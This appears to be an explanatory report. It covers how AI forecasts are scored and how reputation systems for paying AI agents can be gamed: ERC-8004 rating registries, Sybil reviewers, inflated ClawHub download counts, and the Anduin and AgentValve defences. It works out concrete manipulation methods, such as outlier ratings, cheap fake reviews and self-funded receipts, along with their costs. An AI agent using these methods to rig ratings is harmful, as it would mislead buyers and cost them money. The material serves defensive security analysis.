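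Errors that favour one side are more serious than random ones. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that the sources chatbots cited were overwhelmingly credible but leaned left overall. It isn't clear whether this lean changed the chatbots' verdicts. Forethought would let readers choose which sources to trust on controversial subjects. The same politician could then have a good record with one reader and a bad one with another, and would have less reason to fear a bad record.

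Several small projects tried such records in 2026. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, used Claude and ChatGPT to grade 2,218 claims from the newsletter of Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. Another prototype, the AI Prophecy Index, shows the risk of loose wording. It marked a prediction about $100 billion of AI revenue as confirmed by adding up the cloud revenues of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, while acknowledging that the companies don't report AI revenue separately.

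AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has two language models check its verdicts without seeing each other's answers. This check can catch a misread source but not a poor choice of test. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and said people should stop training radiologists. The Ledger marked this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase counts strongly against Hinton's advice, but it doesn't measure whether a model reads scans better than a radiologist does.

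### How the choice of questions changes the verdict

Todd (2026) graded 18 months of AI forecasts by hand in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters on the same panel expected less, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

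Other scorekeepers reached different verdicts.

| Scorekeeper | Questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Mainly benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, from early 2025 to October 2026 | Almost everyone was too slow |
| Epoch AI | Benchmark scores at the end of 2025 | The median forecast was mostly close |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" public predictions | One of the five settled predictions came true |

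Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also includes FrontierMath. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters therefore look accurate on FrontierMath in this record but not in another, depending on whom the scorekeeper asked and for which date.

The Ledger's low success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the loudest predictions are likely to be the most extreme. Its yes-or-no grades also make near misses look like complete failures. A prediction that comes true a year late gets no credit in the Ledger, while Todd treats it as slightly optimistic. Three of the Ledger's four misses were predictions for 2025 by the company leaders Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

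Todd's list has a different weakness in that many of its questions share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that many of the forecasts were too low because it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. A forecaster who misjudged the trend would then be wrong about mathematics, coding and perhaps revenue. Witkowski and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every question is a copy of the first, so the extra ones provide no further evidence about who is the better forecaster. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far, so a list with more economic questions would have made them look better.

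Counting each claim once also ignores that some claims matter more than others. Marcus may be right more often than wrong, but Todd reports that in 2025 he dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that turned out to be one of the few to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. That one mistake may matter more than dozens of correct remarks about chatbot errors to a reader deciding whom to believe about AI.

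Scorekeepers can reduce these problems by publishing their rules for choosing claims before they know the outcomes, and then sampling claims at random. It is harder to compare people fairly when they answer different questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, makes this objection to ForecastBench in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, the AI systems have since answered different ones, and the two groups' scores can be compared only through a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Few politicians or chief executives would agree to answer the same set of questions, so a tracker would have to compare each of them with a baseline forecast for the claims they chose to make.

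## Registries and marketplaces for AI agents

An AI agent may buy an exchange rate or a translated paragraph from another agent that it has never dealt with, often with no track record to check. Many agents pay through x402, a system in which a web server answers a request with a price and the buyer's software replies with a signed payment. In a large sample of these payments from 2026, the median was one cent. A loss that small isn't worth a lawsuit, and checking the supplier by hand would cost far more than the purchase. But an agent can make thousands of purchases without supervision, so it needs an automatic way to avoid suppliers that take the money and send back something useless.

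### How the ERC-8004 registries work

ERC-8004 is a public standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, attributes the standard to authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. Registries that follow the standard have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026 and now exist on more than 20 networks. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that they held more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

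Suppose someone runs an agent that translates contracts. The owner enters it in the identity registry, which gives it a number and a link to a file describing its services. After a job, a customer can post a rating (95, for example) in the feedback registry, with up to two labels, such as "quality", and a link to further details. The owner can't rate the agent, but anyone else can, including people who have never used it.

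A third registry is for independent checks of particular pieces of work. For example, a validator might redo part of the translation after putting down a deposit that it loses if it reports dishonestly. This registry would come closest to recording outcomes, but Singh reported in September 2026 that its developers had withdrawn it for further work.

An early draft of the *ERC-8004* standard (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) let customers rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted the job. This would have stopped strangers from attacking a rival's score, though an owner could still have authorised fake customers. The version now in use has no such rule.

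Ratings can also become attached to the wrong agent. Someone can buy an identity together with its good record, much as a seller might buy an old marketplace account. Switching an agent to a new AI model can also change its behavior overnight, so a rating from last month may describe a very different agent.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch until 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

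The researchers then tested whether an agent's average rating could serve as a trustworthy score. The feedback registry met none of their four conditions: the ratings must be comparable, a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and faking a score must cost more than it can earn.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
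| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers suspected of being Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing suspected Sybil reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The ratings aren't comparable because reviewers choose their own labels and scales. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these recorded an agent's revenue. If an agent has nine ratings of 60 and one revenue figure of 1,600, its average is 214. Looking at one label at a time doesn't solve the problem, because some reviewers use "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100.

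A single reviewer can also move the average to any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

changes the average to τ. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero, and the registry accepts numbers far larger than that.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this attack, but most agents have so few ratings that a handful of false ones is enough to raise their average. With that limit, raising the average of an agent with n ratings from m to τ takes n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings and an average of 85 needs two perfect ratings to reach 90. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median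 rating instead of the average, which would protect an agent with hundreds of honest ratings. It would do little for an agent with four ratings, because five false ones would control the median and cost less than two cents on Base.

Almost none of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. The researchers found neither a payment receipt nor a reference to a specific task in 98.7% to 100% of ratings. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, and that group wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, but a buyer can't tell them apart from people who invented their ratings.

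The only cost of faking a rating is the transaction fee, a median of $0.0027 on Base. As a rough measure of what a score is worth, Xiong and colleagues used the money agents on Base had received through payments that clearly belonged to them. The median was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a false rating. This excludes agents without any such payments, so the typical registered agent probably had less at stake. Past income is also not the same as what an attacker would gain, and the researchers didn't study whether false ratings had led anyone to lose money, so their results don't show how often faking is profitable.

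### How the researchers identified Sybil reviewers

A new blockchain account needs currency for transaction fees, so someone has to fund it before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to whoever had first funded that one, and so on. They treated reviewers with the same original funder as members of one suspected campaign.

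This method can wrongly flag honest reviewers. The researchers excluded money that came from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, because unrelated people often use the same one. But a currency exchange can also pay many unrelated customers from one ordinary account. If two of these customers rated agents, they would look like one person using two identities. A company might also fund several accounts to test agents honestly.

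The method can miss dishonest reviewers too. An attacker can fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which rated ten agents 100 each. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. The researchers found this group only by looking beyond the contract to the person who had used it.

Many of the suspected groups behave as if they are coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, for example, 20 accounts with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of only 312 agents, and 73% of these ratings were exactly 70, a pattern unlikely to come from independent customers.

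Coordinated reviews didn't always raise agents' scores, however. When the researchers recalculated the scores of agents that also had other feedback, they found that suspected Sybil reviews had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered them by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base. Much of this activity may therefore be automated posting that isn't meant to promote any particular agent. It still makes the scores useless to a buyer, since 86.8% of the rated agents on Base have no other feedback.

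### Why the designers left scoring to others

In the 2025 draft of ERC-8004, De Rossi and colleagues expected separate services to calculate reputation scores outside the blockchain, and didn't intend a plain average to serve as the score. The later text published by Ethereum also mentions services for scoring agents. The registry's averaging function requires the user to specify which reviewers to include. According to Singh, people who discussed the proposal argued that a single official score would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever controlled it.

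This design makes sense because if every buyer used the same formula, a trick that worked on one would work on all of them. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the services expected to judge reviewers didn't yet exist, and that any scoring service has to start from the same unreliable records. The company Helixa already calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but these help only the buyers who use them.

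Singh suggests counting only reviews with proof of payment, and Xiong and colleagues want the registry to require such proof. Reviewers on Base had already claimed to have it for 770 ratings, but 92.6% of those ratings came from suspected Sybil reviewers, the same share as among ratings without proof. The registry doesn't check the proof, so reviewers can make it up.

Even if every receipt is checked, an agent's owner can still fake a review. The owner can create a fake customer, have it pay the agent $100, and then post a glowing review with a genuine receipt. The owner keeps control of the $100, so the review costs only the transaction fees.

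### Download counts on ClawHub

Popularity rankings can also be gamed. ClawHub is a public directory of add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. In 2026 experiments, security researchers published test add-ons there, inflated their download counts and saw them rise to the top of the rankings.

Like GitHub stars, the count didn't measure whether anybody found the software useful. A mistake can do more harm on ClawHub than in a one-cent purchase, because an add-on may gain access to whatever the agent can reach, such as its owner's files or email.

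### Rating providers by payments already made

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a rating that counts payments only if they would cost an attacker real money. They work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 buyers use. Their data cover 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The payments came from 162,882 buyers and went to 50,390 providers.

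Ramji and colleagues prefer payments to reviews partly because, they write, agents have left fewer than 4,000 ratings. They cite Xiong and colleagues, whose table adds up to 155,300 ratings. Ramji and colleagues may have confused ratings with reviewers, of which the table lists 3,767, or they may have counted only the 3,058 ratings on Ethereum. Either way, reviews aren't as scarce as they suggest, though few are reliable.

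Anduin starts with the providers a buyer has already paid, finds other customers of those providers, and rates the other providers those customers have paid. Each buyer therefore gets a personal set of ratings. Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not apply to these ratings because it covers only reputations that treat all users alike.

Suppose an agent has paid a weather service $4 and now needs a map service. One other customer has paid $8 to the weather service and $8 to a map service, and a second has paid $1 to each. Ramji's team offers three ways to rate the map service.

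The simplest version treats each payment as a pipe that can carry one unit of water per dollar. Water flows from the agent to the weather service, then through the two other customers to the map service. The agent's $4 payment is the narrowest pipe, so at most 4 units get through and the map service's rating is 4. This version can't distinguish well between popular providers, because many of them reach the same limit. It produced ties for 78% of buyers.

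Another version calculates the flow through each customer separately and adds the results. The large customer contributes 4, because the agent's payment still limits the flow, and the small one contributes 1, so the rating is 5.

The third version, amplified flow, multiplies the capacity of the agent's pipe by the number of customers who have paid both services. Two customers have, so the pipe can carry 8 units instead of 4. The customers' own payments could carry 9, so the pipe limits the rating to 8. A large customer can count for more in this version, but the agent's own $4 no longer caps the rating, because each further customer who has paid both services adds another 4 units of capacity.

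### Why a false rating costs real money

A fraudster now opens a fake map service and creates 1,000 fake customers. These customers can pay the fake service any amount, because the money goes back to the fraudster. But they count only if they have also paid the weather service, and the fraudster doesn't get that money back.

The proof assumes that the fraudster doesn't own any provider the agent already uses, and that no honest buyer has paid the fake service. Every route from the agent to the fake service must then pass through a payment from a fake customer to an honest provider. If these payments add up to m dollars, at most m units of water can get through, however wide the other pipes are, so the fake service's rating can't exceed m.

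Amplified flow has the same limit because it widens only the agent's own pipe and leaves the fake customers' payments as they are. When the flows are added up separately, each fake customer contributes no more than it has paid to honest providers, so the total again can't exceed m, however many identities the fraudster creates. To beat the real map service's amplified rating of 8, the fraudster must pay the weather service more than $8, whether through one customer or 1,000.

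Collaborative filtering, the standard method for "customers who bought this also bought that" recommendations, has no such protection. In the version that Ramji's team tested, a provider's score is the number of customers it shares with the buyer's existing providers. The real map service has a score of two. A fraudster can beat it with three fake customers who each make a tiny payment to the fraudster's service and to one of the buyer's existing providers. With a transaction fee of 1.7 cents, the six payments cost about 10 cents.

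### Accuracy and attack cost measured together

A rating that gave every provider the same score would be impossible to manipulate but useless to buyers, so Ramji and colleagues measured both accuracy and attack cost on the same data. They calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June 2026, then identified the first new provider each buyer paid in the next 30 days. They counted a rating as accurate if it had ranked that provider first. Buyers had 381 candidates on average, so a random guess would rarely be right.

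The researchers measured attack cost by adding a fake provider to the data and calculating the least an attacker would have to spend to put it first for every buyer in the test. In the table, Anduin's three versions measure payments in dollars plus fees.

| Rating method | Buyers whose next provider came first | Cost of taking first place |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
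| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, simple flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin, separate flows | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Amplified flow was about as accurate as collaborative filtering and 23 times as expensive to attack. Ranking by the number of buyers looks safest only because the most popular provider had a huge lead. Reaching the top 25 would cost $310 under that ranking, $554 under amplified flow and $50 under collaborative filtering.

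Ramji's team also reports an accuracy of 23.6% for amplified flow, compared with 23.2% for collaborative filtering. The difference is only about three buyers, far too few to show that one method predicts better. The 23.6% comes from a version that uses the logarithm of each buyer's spending, so that one large payment counts for less. The $8,259 figure applies to the version in the table, not to this one.

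Using logarithms of the amounts could make an attack cheaper. In the map example, replacing each amount with the natural logarithm of one plus that amount lowers the real service's amplified rating from 8 to about 2.9. The logarithm shrinks large payments much more than small ones, so ten fake customers who each pay the weather service 34 cents would give the fake service a slightly higher rating. The attack would cost $3.40 plus fees, instead of more than $8.

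For the version in the table, the attack cost equals 20% of what all the test buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. But an attacker could target just the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612. Taking first place in that buyer's ranking would cost $291, and the attack would pay off if the buyer then spent more than that on a worthless service. The same attack would cost $1.86 under collaborative filtering, so Anduin is a big improvement, but it doesn't always make faking cost more than the value at stake.

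### What a purchase leaves out

The outcome in this test is the next purchase, which is a poor measure of quality. If a buyer pays for a map and receives a blank page, Anduin still treats the payment as a recommendation, so even the victims of a fraud improve the fraudster's rating. Their payments also violate the proof's assumption that no honest buyer has paid the fake service.

Repeat purchases would be better evidence, because a disappointed buyer is less likely to return. About 51% of buyer-provider pairs had dealt with each other only once. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, the accuracy of amplified flow rose to 25.5%. They didn't calculate an attack cost for this version because they had no way to put a price on waiting. Repeat purchases still predict future purchases better than they measure quality, since an agent may keep using a bad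 service that nobody has told it to replace.

Using Anduin to choose providers would also affect the test of its accuracy. If agents automatically bought from the top-ranked provider, that provider would nearly always get the next purchase, and the rating would look accurate however bad the provider was. To avoid this, an operator could let some agents choose without seeing the ratings, or pay for independent checks of a random sample of jobs.

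The test also covered very few buyers. Of the 136,646 who made a payment in the 90-day period, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. Of these, 813 first paid an established provider (one with at least two customers) that they hadn't used before. Ten per cent of them accounted for 91% of the group's spending. The results may therefore provide little evidence about agents that buy occasionally, and none about how well Anduin would judge a new provider.

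The rating also works poorly for new buyers and providers. A buyer with no past payments gets no ratings, and a new provider remains unrated until a customer of one of the buyer's existing providers tries it. Ramji's team suggests that new buyers start with a list of approved providers. This would help them but give whoever writes the list much of the power that these open markets are supposed to avoid. An excellent new provider might wait a long time for its first customer while agents kept buying from established ones.

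A patient attacker can also get around the assumption about existing providers by running the weather service and providing accurate forecasts. The fake customers can then pay it large amounts at almost no cost, because the attacker gets that money back too. Under the simple flow rating, the fake map service still can't get more than 4, the amount the agent itself has paid for forecasts. Amplified flow is more accurate but lacks this limit, because each fake customer widens the agent's pipe. This makes it more vulnerable to an attacker who first earns a buyer's trust.

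### Asking buyers what happened

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose that a marketplace collect outcomes directly from buyers. Each buyer would regularly report how often it had used a provider, how many jobs had succeeded, and the work's quality, speed and cost. The marketplace would combine these reports with data on how often buyers chose each provider. Providers could confirm the number of jobs, and the marketplace would audit 1% to 5% of the reports.

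Reports would lose half their weight every one to seven days, so the score would reflect a change in an agent's model sooner. Suppose an agent has succeeded at 95% of its jobs for 100 days, then switches to a cheaper model and succeeds at only 60%. Three days later, an average of all its jobs would still be 94%. If reports lost half their weight every day, the score would already have fallen to about 64%. However, a rarely used agent would have very few recent reports, so its score would depend heavily on luck.

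These reports come closer to real outcomes than payments do, but they depend on the buyer's honesty and judgement. A provider's confirmation shows only that a job took place. An agent that can't read the target language may record a fluent but wrong translation as a success. A competitor could also buy a few cheap jobs and report them all as failures. So far, Krishanamachari and Rajesh have tested the ranking only in simulations, where they set each agent's true quality.

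### Limiting the money at risk

Another approach is to limit how much money dishonest agents can take, since some will get through. In AgentValve, a system designed by Zhang and colleagues, each agent gives a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment can go ahead only if one or more chains of trust from the buyer to the provider together have enough room for the full amount.

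Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a group of fraudsters, and no other honest agent trusts that group. All payments from honest buyers to the fraudsters must use that $20 of trust. While a payment awaits feedback, AgentValve reserves the trust it used so that no other payment can use it. The fraudsters can therefore never have more than $20 of honest buyers' money at risk at one time, even if they create 10,000 identities and claim to trust each other with millions. A rule that gave each identity its own $20 limit would put $200,000 at risk.

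After a job, the buyer reports whether it was satisfied. A positive report releases the reserved trust and adds direct trust in the provider equal to the payment. A neutral report only releases the reserved trust, and a negative one permanently removes it. If four buyers pay the fraudsters $5 each and all report fraud, the $20 is gone and the fraudsters can't take any more money through those two agents.

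Malicious buyers could misuse negative reports to destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang's team proves that this damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what the attackers paid to honest agents. If a chain can have at most six links, attackers can destroy at most five dollars of trust for every dollar they pay. A new provider can also buy its first trust with a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so it doesn't have to wait for a customer as it would under Anduin. AgentValve gets this initial trust from a few agents its operators chose as trustworthy, much as EigenTrust relies on pre-trusted peers.

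The protection also makes many payments fail. The researchers built a network of only 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between randomly chosen accounts. Even with their most generous limits on the length and number of chains, only half succeeded. Of the rest, 44 could not have succeeded under any limits because there wasn't enough trust between the two accounts. Nearly all payments succeeded in larger artificial networks with more connections, but real markets may not develop that way.

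Approving a typical payment with AgentValve on Ethereum would cost between 4 and 21 cents, while the median x402 payment is one cent. AgentValve therefore makes more sense for larger purchases, unless it can run on a much cheaper blockchain.

The $20 limit also applies only to money at risk at any one moment, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, AgentValve treats their silence as a neutral report and releases the trust. The fraudsters can then take another $20, reaching $200 after ten unnoticed rounds. They can also raise the limit by doing honest work first, because every satisfied customer adds trust that they can later abuse. A longer deadline would catch more frauds, but honest providers would have to wait longer to reuse their trust. The system works best for services that fail visibly, such as a download that never arrives,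 and worst for services such as investment advice, which a buyer may not be able to judge for years.
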